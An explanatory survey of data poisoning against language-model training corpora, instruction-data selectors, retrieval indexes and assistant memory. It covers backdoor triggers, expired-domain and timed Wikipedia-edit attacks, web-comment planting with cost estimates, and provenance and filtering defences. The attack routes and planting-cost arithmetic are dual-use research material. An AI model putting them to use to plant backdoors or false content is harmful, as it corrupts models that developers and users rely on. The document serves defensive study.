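# Data poisoning of training and retrieval pipelines: inclusion, attribution and realisation

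## What a poisoning attack is and the three stages it must pass

Data poisoning means planting adversarial content in data that a learned system trains on or retrieves from. The planted content, called poison, can be a comment under a news article, a mislabelled photograph, a record in a purchased dataset, or an entry in an assistant's memory. The attacker usually has no access to the system, so they leave poison where the system's builders or search component will pick it up.

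Authors disagree about how much the term "poisoning" covers. The US standards agency NIST (2025) limits it to attacks on the training stage, and classes doctored documents that a model reads at run time as indirect prompt injection. Researchers who attack search-backed systems and assistants' memories mostly call their work poisoning too. The wider sense is more useful for comparing attacks, because the attacker faces much the same series of obstacles in both cases.

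Data poisoning is older than language models. In 2004, three researchers at Dalhousie University added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. In one test, the share of flagged messages that really were spam fell from 84% to 67%, according to Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006). In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made a popular filter useless by controlling 1% of its training messages. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg applied the idea to neural image classifiers, including a street-sign classifier that mistook stop signs for speed limit signs whenever a particular sticker was on them.

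### From web page to deployed model

Training data for a language model begins with a crawl, in which programs visit web pages and store what they find. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages. Sites can keep crawlers out with a file of directives, rate limits or legal terms, so the crawl is only a partial sample of the web. An extraction tool then converts each stored page from HTML to plain text and discards menus, boilerplate and anything else that does not look like content, which removes much of what a reader sees in a browser.

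Planted text must next pass the filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated running planted web comments through the filters behind Dolma 3, an open training corpus. The first filters are simple rules on document length, repetition, blocked addresses and the proportion of symbols. A language check keeps only text that is probably English. A small classifier then scores each document for quality, and the score is compared with a threshold for that document's topic. Such pipelines also remove duplicates.

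A data selector is similar to a quality filter but stricter. It scores every candidate example and keeps only the best, up to a fixed limit. Selectors are common for instruction data, which pairs requests with good answers. *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection* (Ren, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual process, in which a model's owner gathers records from public datasets, synthetic generators and outside vendors, scores them all with a program, and trains only on the highest-scoring ones.

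Training has two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large corpus. Post-training turns the result into an assistant or agent. In the version NIST outlines, developers fine-tune the model on ideal answers, build a reward model from human comparisons of answers, and then apply reinforcement learning against that reward model. Once deployed, the model also receives requests that were not in its training data.

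Post-training uses additional data, which is smaller in volume and often comes from many contributors, so an attacker can choose where to insert poison. Poison that arrives on a web page must survive every later step, including further training on clean examples. Poison in a vendor's instruction records bypasses the crawl and most of the steps after it, but it still has to get past the selector.

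### From question to retrieved answer

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) does not change the model's weights. It first fetches documents, then gives them to a language model to answer the question.

The operator begins by building an index, a database of texts from sources such as Wikipedia, news sites or a company's own files. When a question arrives, the retriever looks for the texts most relevant to it. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, give the standard form. One encoder, f_Q, turns the question Q into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Another encoder, f_T, does the same for each text T in the database. The retriever scores every text by

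S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

where Sim is a measure of closeness such as the cosine of the angle between the two lists, and it returns the k texts with the highest scores. Many systems add a reranker, a slower model that looks again at the candidates and reorders them. Last comes the generator, the language model that receives the question, the fetched texts and the operator's standing instructions, and writes the answer.

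In retrieval poisoning, the generator need not learn anything, so a planted document can work as soon as it is in the index and stops working once someone deletes it. The retriever also selects documents anew for each query, so a document that ranks first for one query may not be retrieved for the next.

Assistants with long-term memory have a similar pipeline, except that the assistant writes its own index. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studies cases in which an assistant reads a doctored document, stores a false note about its user, and retrieves the note in a later conversation, when the document is no longer present.

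### Damage, backdoors and rates

Some attacks aim only to make a system unusable. NIST calls these availability attacks. Nelson and colleagues, for example, filled spam with words that occur in legitimate mail. A filter trained on those messages began to flag legitimate mail as spam, and the researchers expected users to stop using it. Such attacks are hard to miss because they lower the ordinary measures of accuracy.

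Other attackers want to implant one behaviour and leave the rest of the system intact. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, split this group into targeted attacks, which change the output on chosen inputs, and backdoor attacks. A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger is present, such as a word, a string or a whole situation. In the street-sign experiment the trigger was the sticker. On images without it, the backdoored network lost less than one percentage point of accuracy, so a buyer who tested it on ordinary photographs would have had no reason to reject it. Triggers for language models can be more abstract. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, include sentence structure among them and note that some attacks have no trigger, because the attacker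 picks existing inputs and leaves them unmodified.

The BadNets attacker also trained the network on the victim's behalf, and so could alter the training procedure as well as the data. Fendley and colleagues call this model poisoning. In data poisoning proper, the victim trains the model using their own procedure, and the attacker has to get past whatever checks that procedure contains.

The categories overlap a little in retrieval. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026), a paper on locating poisoned passages, cites an attack in which a single "blocker" document makes a system refuse to answer chosen questions. This damages the system, but only on a handful of queries, so its general accuracy would barely change.

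The poison count is the number of poisoned examples, and the poison rate is their share of all the data. The rate depends on the unit used to measure it. When Nelson and colleagues raised their attack to 204 emails, the emails made up about 2% of the messages in the training set but contained more than six times as many tokens as all the original mail, because each one included most of a dictionary. Graf and colleagues measure rates as shares of tokens and test values from 0.1% down to 0.001%, so their rates cannot be compared directly with the 2%, which is a share of messages.

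The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker's intended behaviour appears. It means little without the conditions of the test. Zou and colleagues reached 97% on a set of factual questions, with five malicious texts per question in a database of about 2.7 million clean ones. The five texts were in the database because the experimenters put them there. The 97% therefore covers retrieval and answering, and leaves open how an outsider would get a text into the database at all. (The authors argue that editing a few Wikipedia pages would do.)

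Poisoning also differs from the more familiar attack in which a user types a message to make the model break its rules. NIST calls this direct prompting, and the attacker is the primary user. The typed text is certain to reach the model and takes effect, if it does, within the conversation. A poisoner is absent when the system misbehaves, and the person using it is often the victim. Indirect prompt injection is closer to poisoning. A third party puts instructions into a page or file that the model will read, and if a retriever must first find that page in an index, the attack counts as poisoning in the wide sense. Zou and colleagues still distinguish the two. They note that ordinary injection text is not designed to be retrieved and that detectors find planted commands quite reliably, whereas their own texts contain a false statement and no command.

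### Inclusion, attribution, realisation

An attack on a training or retrieval pipeline must pass the same three stages. Inclusion means the poison enters the data that the system draws on. Attribution means the pipeline's filters, selectors or rankers pick the poison and give it weight. Realisation means the deployed system then behaves as the attacker intended.

In training, crawl and extraction decide inclusion, filters and data selectors decide attribution, and realisation runs from the first weight update through post-training to the reply that a user eventually sees. In retrieval, a document achieves inclusion when it enters the index and attribution when the retriever and reranker pass it to the generator. Realisation is a changed answer. For a single piece of poison and a single test of the system, the stages multiply:

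P(success) = P(included) × P(selected given included) × P(behaviour changes given both)

Each factor is conditional, so it has to describe poison that has already passed the earlier stages, which may be an unusual subset of what the attacker planted.

Suppose a document has an 80% chance of entering the data, a 60% chance of being selected once there, and a 50% chance of changing the system's behaviour once selected. The chance that the whole attack works is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24. A laboratory test that places the poison directly in the final training set, or gives it straight to the generator, sets the first two probabilities to 1 and so measures 0.5. That result is valid for the last stage, but it is about twice the chance that the whole attack works.

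Tests of poisoning attacks have long tended to assume that the attack has already passed the early stages. Nelson and colleagues called this the contamination assumption, meaning that the attacker can control some of the training data. Ren and colleagues observe that poisoning studies still typically start from poison that has already reached training. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, make the same criticism of research on fine-tuning attacks, where a poisoned sample that the data selector drops cannot affect the model, however potent it is.

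There are good reasons to test the stages separately, though, and Pulipaka and colleagues do so deliberately. One of the assistants in their study, Claude Sonnet 4.6, stored the false memory only 15 times in the tests aimed at its actions, far too few to judge how it would later use such a memory. An end-to-end test would mostly have measured failures at the first stage. Separate tests also show where an attack fails, and a defender who suspects that the outer barriers are weak will want to know how much harm an attack can do once it gets past them. The study also reports end-to-end rates. Retrieved memories led to the attacker's intended action in 60–89% of evaluations, depending on the model, while the end-to-end rate for agent tasks related to the attacker's goal was at most 66%.

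It is hard to test a pretraining attack from start to finish. To avoid spamming real websites, Graf and colleagues simulated placing comments and estimated that about 0.13% of pages would carry a planted comment into the final corpus. They tested the effect on behaviour in separate models trained with controlled doses of poison. It is reasonable to combine these results, but no single experiment followed the poison from a web page to a chatbot's answer.

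### Where the multiplication misleads

Using the formula to multiply the best figures for each stage from different papers may not describe a real attack, because an edit that helps poison pass one stage can make it less likely to pass another.

Changes that help a poisoned text get selected can weaken its harmful effect. Zou and colleagues give the clearest example. A text identical to the user's question would score very highly with the retriever because their embeddings would closely match, but it would contain no false answer for the generator to repeat. The same tension arises with data selectors in training. Ren and colleagues found that raising a record's score tends to weaken the harmful content, while crudely preserving that content makes the record look low in value. Li and colleagues encountered the tension in their own search procedure, where demanding high quality too early restricted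 exploration and ignoring quality degraded the text.

Multiplying rates from experiments on different documents can overstate an attack's chance of success, as an invented example shows. Suppose every document is included. Version A, written to rank well, has a 0.9 chance of being selected and, once selected, a 0.2 chance of changing the answer, for 0.18 overall. Version B, written to persuade, has chances of 0.3 and 0.8, for 0.24 overall. Someone who combines the 0.9 from one experiment with the 0.8 from the other will get 0.72, three times the better document's true chance.

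This conflict is weak evidence that a pipeline is safe, because all three groups got round it. Zou and colleagues gave each job to a separate part of the text, Ren and colleagues generated many harmful candidates and submitted the one that scored best, and Li and colleagues optimised for harm first and quality afterwards. Sometimes there is hardly any conflict. Graf and colleagues saw no significant change in extraction and quality filtering when they swapped natural comments for adversarial ones, presumably because a short comment makes little difference to the score of the page around it. The trade-off is still a reason to measure all the stages on the same poison.

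The other difficulty is that the chain follows one piece of poison, while a training attack usually depends on several. A model learns a behaviour from the poisoned examples that survive, so realisation depends on how many get through. Graf and colleagues calculate that if each poisoned document has probability p of reaching the final corpus, an attacker who wants n of them there must attempt about n/p placements. They set n at 250, a figure from earlier pretraining experiments.

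In the invented example, the first two stages together pass 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 of the documents, so the attacker should plan on planting 250/0.48, or roughly 520. If the documents pass or fail independently, the chance that at least 250 survive rises sharply around that number. With 450 planted documents, the expected number of survivors is 216, give or take about 11, and the attack almost never reaches 250. With 600, the expected number is 288, and it almost always does. A low pass rate per document therefore increases the number of documents the attacker must plant, but may not change the final odds. Whether that number is prohibitive depends on the cost of placing each document, which is low for automated comments.

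Documents probably don't survive filtering independently, because those from one attacker tend to resemble each other, and a rule that removes one may remove them all. In that case, either several hundred documents survive or none do, so the planner's figure of 520 is irrelevant.

A retrieval attack can succeed with far fewer documents. If one document is enough to change the answer to a question, the attacker needs only one success, and each extra document is another chance. Five documents with a 0.24 chance each would give 1 − 0.76⁵, or about 0.75, again assuming independence. The real chance is lower when the documents are near-copies, because they rise and fall together in the ranking. They also compete for the same k places in the generator's context. Even at the same success rate, a retrieval attack can be considerably less serious than a backdoor. A successful document affects only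 the queries for which it ranks, and only while it stays in the index, whereas a successful backdoor is in the weights and responds to the trigger for every user of the model.

### Other names for the same stages

Almost every paper cuts the chain in its own way, and the labels overlap without matching.

| Work | System | Inclusion | Attribution | Realisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graf and colleagues | Pretraining on web text | Injection, then capture by crawler and extractor | Not filtered | Separate training experiments |
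| Ren and colleagues | Instruction tuning | Assumed: the supplier submits records | Selector compatibility | Payload preservation |
| Zou and colleagues | RAG | Assumed | Retrieval condition | Generation condition |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Assistant memory | Injection | Retrieval | Adversarial usage |

A few of these terms are easy to misread. Graf and colleagues divide their chain into injection and survival, and "survival" covers crawling, extraction and filtering. Their "poison inclusion" therefore covers everything through the last filter, and their 0.13% already includes the attribution stage. Ren and colleagues use "survival" only for the selector's step. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for poisoned agent memories, covers insertion and retrieval. It also measures persistence, when a later session retrieves the entry that first held the poison, and propagation, when the poison has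 spread to other entries.

"Attribution" is the most confusing of these terms because it already has two other meanings. One, often found in machine-learning papers under the name "data attribution", is finding which data caused a given behaviour. A clearer name for this is data tracing. Tracing works backwards from an output that someone has noticed to the examples behind it, whereas the attribution stage runs forwards and happens whether or not anyone is looking. *MemoryDojo* uses the word in the tracing sense, for whether a stored memory is attributable to a planted item. *Needle-in-RAG* also does tracing, down to the span of characters in a retrieved text. The technique that NIST lists as poison forensics is tracing too, since it starts from an attack discovered in deployment and works back to the malicious training samples.

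Security analysts use "attribution" to mean working out who carried out an attack. Data tracing may help them, but it identifies only the data involved. Ren and colleagues go further with a test that flags any supplier whose records the selector picks far more often than chance would explain. Even then, the supplier may have scraped the records from somewhere else in good faith.

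## How adversarial text enters a training corpus

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an outsider with little money could get poison into training data, rather than assuming it was already there. They found two methods: one exploits datasets whose contents can change after publication, and the other exploits Wikipedia, which anyone can edit and whose operators took public snapshots at predictable times.

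### Expired domains

A large image dataset such as LAION-400M is a list of about 400 million web addresses with captions. The maintainers do not distribute the pictures, because of storage costs, privacy or copyright, so anyone training on them has to download each one from its original address. The picture at an address can change after the list is published. Website owners lease their domain names, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the name and serve whatever they like at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues called this split-view poisoning, because the model builder receives a different picture from the one the maintainer saw.

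The team looked up every domain in ten such datasets in May and August 2022 and checked which of the dead ones were for sale. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. COYO-700M, a newer list, took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it came out $1,000 would already buy the domains hosting 0.1% of its images.

An attack on an old list works only if people still download it, so the researchers bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests. They counted a visitor only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on those domains and at least half of its requests were for that dataset. More than 800 downloads in six months met both conditions. The researchers returned error messages, but they could have sent poisoned images in each of these downloads.

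They also tested whether an attacker who controls the images but not the captions can do harm. In a private copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images for each target, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model that matches images with text. They replaced only images hosted on domains that they could have bought for $1,000 in total. The model gave the attacker's chosen label to six of ten target images. In a second test, an image-safety filter that relies on the same kind of model flagged nine of ten harmless images as unsafe. Ten targets is a small sample.

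The researchers found no sign that anyone had done this. In one older dataset, only one domain had changed both its owner and its pictures, and the new owner was a squatter serving advertisements.

### Timed edits to Wikipedia

Editors usually revert vandalism on Wikipedia within a few minutes, so an edit made at a random time is unlikely to reach a training set. But Wikipedia forbids crawlers on the live site and publishes complete copies, called dumps, for bulk users. In 2022 the dump of the English edition began on known dates and went through the articles in order at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach a given article, in most cases to within about 30 minutes. In the attack they called frontrunning, an attacker times a bad edit to be on the page at that moment. The edit then stays in the dump permanently, however quickly an editor removes it from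 the site.

An edit can fail because it is made after the dump has copied the article, or so early that someone reverts it before the copy. In 18 months of edit history, about a third of reversions took more than an hour. The researchers used this history to choose the timing that best balanced the two risks and, without making any edits themselves, estimated a success rate of 6.5%. For other languages, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%, partly because smaller editions are quicker to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict.

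The 6.5% is the average chance that one well-timed edit reaches the dump, not the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could realistically poison. Poisoning 6.5% of the encyclopedia would take an edit to every article, and Carlini and colleagues expected rate limits and bans to prevent anything on that scale. At a 6.5% success rate, getting 250 poisoned articles into the dump would take about 3,800 edits.

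### What became of the remedies

The team proposed cryptographic hashes as a defence against split-view poisoning. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. The maintainer publishes a hash for each picture, and the download program discards any picture whose hash does not match. The maintainers of six datasets, including four from LAION, released hashes after the team contacted them. The team also added a hash-checking option to the download program that had made about three quarters of the requests they logged.

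Checking images against their original hashes stops the attack completely but discards a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. The other 1.8 million had changed, often because a site had resized or re-encoded them. LAION made the check optional for LAION-400M because many users prefer the larger dataset. A perceptual hash tolerates small changes to an image, but an attacker can alter a poisoned image to fool it.

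Reviewers at the conference that accepted the paper complained that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. The team replied that every large dataset released in the previous decade lacked these checks, and that three more had been released without hashes since the team first posted its findings.

Lists of links are still in use. LAION (2024) removed links to suspected child abuse material from its largest list and reissued it, again as links with captions. One version on LAION's Hugging Face page was downloaded 4,269 times in one month in mid-2026, although that figure counts downloads of the list, not the pictures. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoored models, still includes expired domains among the risks in the AI supply chain.

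Carlini and colleagues suggested two changes to how Wikipedia produces its dumps. Copying the articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 90% of them from a one-off edit. Alternatively, the operators could hold a finished dump for a day and apply trusted moderators' corrections before releasing it. Editors catch 50% of bad edits within five minutes and about 90% within a day.

Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, changed its dump schedule in January 2026, but apparently for other reasons. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a ticket on the foundation's public work tracker, records the end of the mid-month dump and the launch of new export files, which the developers recommended as more stable. The plan includes neither a random order nor a review period. Replying to The Anome's *SQL metadata files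 problem*, a bug report from a bot operator, a developer confirmed that the remaining run is on the 1st of the month. An attacker therefore has half as many chances but still knows the date. The 6.5% figure describes the old process and may not hold for the new files. Customers of Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, can refresh their copies on their own schedule, which an outsider would find harder to predict.

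Hashes and better timing would do little to protect an ordinary web crawl. Common Crawl stores copies of pages, so someone who later buys a domain cannot alter the stored copy. But if a page was already poisoned when the crawler arrived, there is no trusted earlier version to compare it with. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from US, UK, Australian and New Zealand agencies, recommends both remedies for the datasets they suit and acknowledges that crawls lack this trusted version. Crawls matter far more than Wikipedia for language models. Common Crawl supplies about 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, while Wikipedia supplies 0.067%.

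### From a comment box to the corpus

Graf and colleagues studied an attacker who owns no website and does not know which pages a developer will use. Such a person can still write in comment sections, which add readers' text to other people's pages. The researchers call their method HalfLife. It estimates the chance that a comment planted on a randomly chosen page reaches the final corpus:

P(reaches corpus) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

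= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The first factor comes from 181,857 pages in a Common Crawl release from late 2025. The researchers searched their code for signs of comment software and found comments on 3.4% of the pages.

To measure the second factor, they replaced the existing comments in the stored copies with planted questions and answers, 37.5 words long on average, and ran the extraction tool that Dolma 3's developers used. The planted text survived extraction in 71.9% of cases. The researchers also posted comments to a private WordPress site and confirmed that the text came through crawling and extraction.

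Filtering removes far more planted text than extraction does. The simple rules kept 28.8% of the pages, the language checks kept 40.4% of the remainder, and the quality classifier kept 47.1% of what was left, so 5.5% of the pages passed all three. Removing duplicates made no difference. Out of a million crawled pages, about 34,000 have comments, 24,000 would still contain the planted text after extraction, and 1,300 would reach the corpus.

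The inclusion rate before any filtering is 2.4%, and the filters then remove about 17 of every 18 planted comments that were included. The comment itself has hardly any effect on whether it is removed. When Graf and colleagues had a language model revise its comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had passed, survival did not rise significantly.

Advertisements turned out to be useless for poisoning text, even though anyone with a budget can buy space on thousands of sites at once. The researchers examined over a million advertising slots on 330,567 crawled pages and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because a browser fills them only when it runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl does not run scripts. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most slots filled, but usually with a frame from another site, whose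 contents are not part of the page's own text. Only 5.6% of slots put any text into the page, and that text was Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray code, none of it written by advertisers.

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose, then train on the result. The 0.13% figure does not account for this step. Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of poison, each in 257 to 310 pages that had already passed the filters, and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

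| Planted content | Share still present after rewriting |
|---|---|
| Claim that one product or company is better than another | 65.3% |
| Harmful answer to a question | 70.0% |
| Trigger attached to the harmful answer | 6.7% |
| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% |
| Word-for-word repetition of a question after a trigger | 1.0% |

Rewriting text keeps its meaning but discards odd wording, so it is a fairly strong defence against backdoors that depend on a rare string. It is a weak defence against plain falsehoods, which a paraphrase may make more fluent.

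### The cost of 250 documents

At 0.13% per page, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the corpus, as in the earlier pretraining experiments, must try

250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages.

Most of those attempts take almost no effort, because 96.6% of the pages have no comments and the attacker's software can skip them. The attacker would post on only about 6,500 pages. Graf and colleagues thought automated commenting could easily handle the total.

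The number of attempts needed would change considerably if a developer trained only on rewritten pages. Getting 250 copies of a false claim into the corpus would take about 290,000 attempts. A backdoor with an unusual trigger would take about 2.8 million attempts and nearly 100,000 posted comments, because the trigger so seldom survives rewriting.

The figure of 250 may not apply here. A 37.5-word comment is a small part of most pages, so 250 pages that each contain one may affect a model less than the 250 documents in the experiments did.

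### How far to trust the estimate

A stranger may be unable to post on a page that has comments, because the thread may be closed or the site may require an account. In a separate tally, Graf and colleagues found 372,883 pages with comment systems, of which 84,429, or 23%, accepted posts without an account. If the attacker could use only those, the chance per crawled page would fall to about 0.03%, and the attacker would have to search more than 800,000 pages. The attacker would still post about 6,500 comments, provided that open pages pass extraction and filtering as often as the others. The researchers warn that some sites also have bot defences that are not visible in a stored page.

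A bigger gap is that the simulation did not test moderation. It replaced comments already on the page with planted text, so no moderator or spam filter could reject it. The private WordPress site did not test moderation either, since its default settings let anyone comment. If sites let through one planted comment in ten, the attacker would have to post 65,000, and if they let through one in a hundred, 650,000. Nobody knows the real acceptance rate, and measuring it would mean spamming real sites. It probably varies with the attacker's skill, because a spam filter that serves many sites can learn to recognise a repeated message.

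The sample also contains only pages that Common Crawl had already fetched. A new comment enters a corpus only if the crawler returns while the comment is still there, and the estimate does not account for this.

Pages on one site tend to pass or fail together because they share a moderator, a layout that affects extraction, and often a subject. One blocklist entry can also remove them all. Suppose an attacker posts 13,000 comments, twice the number that the simple calculation requires. If the pages are independent, about 500 comments should survive, and the attacker will almost certainly have at least 250. If the comments are instead spread over 130 sites, with 100 pages each, and each site passes or fails as a whole, the expected number of survivors is the same, but the chance of ending up with fewer than 250 is about 11%. Using more sites reduces that risk, but the attacker then has to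 get past more moderators.

The 0.13% figure is for a random page, but an attacker can choose which pages to target. Open projects such as Dolma 3 publish their filters, so an outsider can learn which kinds of page are likely to pass. Graf and colleagues also note that in a language with little text online, the same number of comments would make up a much larger share of the data. However, they tested only one filtering pipeline, and the large AI companies use their own crawlers and filters, which may be stricter or looser.

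The 190,000 figure is best treated as a lower estimate for an untargeted campaign. Moderation alone could easily make the true number ten times higher. Even then, the attack would be similar in scale to ordinary comment spam, so cost alone seems unlikely to rule it out.

### Entries that do not go through the open web

Post-training data often comes from paid workers. An early blog post on the subject, vgel.me's *I'm worried about adversarial training data*, suggested that an attacker could bribe low-paid gig workers to plant examples. The blogger also mixed copies of one planted answer into a public set of 51,760 questions and answers and fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on the mixture. With 100 copies, the model recommended a fictional app even when the blogger rephrased the question. With 10 copies, it did so inconsistently. The experiment is evidence about realisation, but it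 did not measure how many workers would accept a bribe or how often a company's checks would catch them.

The same post describes a simpler route, in which an attacker could publish an altered copy of a public fine-tuning dataset under a name that suggests an improved version. Volunteers often copy, edit and re-upload these datasets, and few users read tens of thousands of examples before training on them. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) raises a related worry that standard procedures do not cover people who fake a trusted developer's credentials and modify an existing dataset.

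Developers may also train on what users type or how they rate answers. An attacker would need only ordinary accounts, though perhaps many. The NSA advises companies to apply the same security standards to user feedback as to other training data, but it doesn't estimate how much hostile feedback gets through.

Insiders have the most direct access, since an employee who can write to the final training set could skip the crawl and the filters. Carlini and colleagues excluded insider attacks by assuming that everyone who maintains or distributes a dataset is honest.

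| Entry | What the attacker needs | Evidence on whether poison can get in |
|---|---|---|
| Expired domains | A small sum for registrations | Carlini and colleagues measured prices and counted real downloads |
| Timed Wikipedia edits | Permission to edit, and the dump schedule | Carlini and colleagues estimated success from edit records |
| Web comments | Software that posts on many sites | Graf and colleagues simulated it on stored pages |
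| Advertisements | An advertising budget | Graf and colleagues found that the text does not reach the corpus |
| Contractors | A job, or influence over someone who has one | vgel.me argues that it is plausible |
| Shared datasets | A hosting account, and users who choose the altered copy | vgel.me argues that it is plausible |
| User feedback | Ordinary user accounts | NSA gives a general warning |
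| Insiders | Staff access | NSA gives a general warning |

The best evidence concerns the routes that need the least access, partly because outsiders can study them. Anyone can buy a domain or analyse a public crawl, but testing a contractor's honesty or a company's internal controls requires the company's cooperation. The lack of measurements for contractors and insiders therefore does not mean that those routes are difficult. They may well be more efficient, since a fine-tuning set can be as small as the blogger's 51,760 examples.

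### Checking where data came from

A provenance check establishes where data came from and who has changed it since. Content hashes are the simplest kind. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) extends them to a whole dataset with a Merkle tree. The system computes a hash for each example from its identifier, label and files, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until one is left. Changing any label changes this final hash. The training program recomputes it before loading any data and stops if it does not match the signed original. Checking a single example requires about as many hashes as the tree has levels, roughly 20 for a million examples.

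Ordinary dataset documentation is much weaker. According to *TAIBOM* (2025), which proposes verifiable declarations of training data, the two common formats for listing software components (SPDX and CycloneDX) can store a file's hash but have no proper way to record how a dataset changed over time. Model cards, the summaries that developers publish with their models, do not track dataset versions. The NSA recommends a permanent record of every change, digitally signed by whoever made it. Carlini and colleagues say that a public log would stop a compromised maintainer from quietly giving different versions to different users.

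Hashes and signatures can reveal only tampering that happens after someone records the data. A malicious comment already on a page when a crawler copies it gets a valid hash and signature like everything else. Signatures help more against insiders because they attach a name to each change, but an employee allowed to add examples can also sign poisoned ones.

A developer has to judge the source to catch poison that was there from the start. Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from the main text during extraction, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing successive crawls to find newly added user text. They tested none of these measures. Removing every comment would block the route they studied, but developers might not want to lose so much ordinary conversation. The security blog post *Or How I Learned To Poison The LLM Supply Chain* proposes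 flagging recent Wikipedia additions that cite a single outside source whose domain is equally new.

Another proposal is to trust a claim only when it appears on many different sites. Carlini and colleagues suggested this for pairs of images and captions, and the NSA recommends it for crawled data generally. It works well against an attacker who controls only a few domains. It could backfire against comment spam, because a campaign on thousands of unrelated sites would make a false claim look widely supported. The NSA also advises organisations not to use crawled data for now if they cannot check it properly. A company training a small specialised model can follow this advice, but developers of general language models get most of their text from crawls.

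## How filters and data selectors decide which examples are trained on

Developers collect far more text than they train on. They may discard a poisoned example after collecting it, or train on it several times. Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *MobileLLM-R2*, gathered over 15 trillion tokens from 194 sources for a small Meta language model, then trained it on 1.2 trillion.

### From the pool to the training mix

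MobileLLM-R2 deleted exact copies by comparing hashes, then near-copies whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.92. This removed 11.6% of the tokens, mostly pages that appeared in more than one dataset built from Common Crawl. Deduplication makes repetition less useful to an attacker. It would probably have reduced the 100 copies of a planted answer in the GPT-2 experiment to one. It does little against poison worded differently each time.

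Some developers rely on dataset publishers to remove duplicates. *OPEN-1B* (2026) documents a training run on about 450 billion tokens that relied on the deduplication already done within each public dataset. The developers did not remove the overlap between two large web datasets, so a planted page in both could appear twice in the training data.

Quality classifiers vary widely in strictness. The OPEN-1B developers kept about 25% of one educational web dataset, while the classifier in *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026), a study of how to mix training data, kept about 97% of the English text. The 5.5% pass rate in the comment simulation may therefore not hold elsewhere.

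The developer also sets mixture weights, which are the shares of training that come from each source. Suppose a run of 1.2 trillion tokens takes 58% of its text from a web crawl of 6 trillion tokens and 1% from a reference collection of 5 billion tokens. The crawl supplies about 700 billion tokens, so the model trains on roughly 12% of its documents. The reference collection supplies 12 billion, so the model trains on each of its documents 2.4 times on average. A poisoned document in the reference collection is therefore trained on about 20 times as often, on average, as one in the crawl.

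Real pipelines limit this effect but do not remove it. The MobileLLM-R2 team allowed at most four passes over any source. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model trained on Dolma 3, describes "quality-aware upsampling", in which better-scoring documents appear more often. The MobileLLM-R2 team also used scores to set source weights. They sampled documents according to how closely their word sequences matched a target set, then gave each source a weight equal to its share of the accepted samples. A high score can therefore keep a poisoned document in the data and cause the model to be trained on it more often.

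### Scoring by difficulty, quality or influence

Data selectors score instruction records in several ways. Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) compares how hard an answer is for a model to predict with and without the instruction. DEITA, AlpaGasus and DataMan use language models to rate quality. Other selectors estimate how much each record would improve the model on a chosen task.

Data selectors that prefer difficult examples can favour poisoned ones. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025) tested a selector that picks the images a classifier is least sure about. In one experiment where 0.5% of the images were poisoned, it selected 81% of the poisoned images, while random choice selected 12%.

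The idea of estimated influence comes from statistics. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied it to machine learning with this formula:

I(z, z′) = −∇L(z′, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

- z is a training example, and z′ is a target example on which the developer wants the model to do well.
- L(z, θ) is the loss, a measure of how badly a model with parameters θ predicts z.
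- θ̂ is the set of parameters with the lowest average loss over all n training examples.
- ∇L is the gradient, a list of how fast the loss changes as each parameter increases.
- H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the average training loss curves around θ̂. Its inverse, H⁻¹, gives more weight to directions in which the other training examples offer little resistance.
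- The mark ᵀ turns the first gradient on its side so that the whole product comes out as one number.

That number is the rate at which the loss on z′ changes as z gets slightly more weight in training. A negative value means that giving z more weight lowers the loss. Removing z changes the loss on z′ by about −I/n, so the formula estimates an example's effect without retraining the model.

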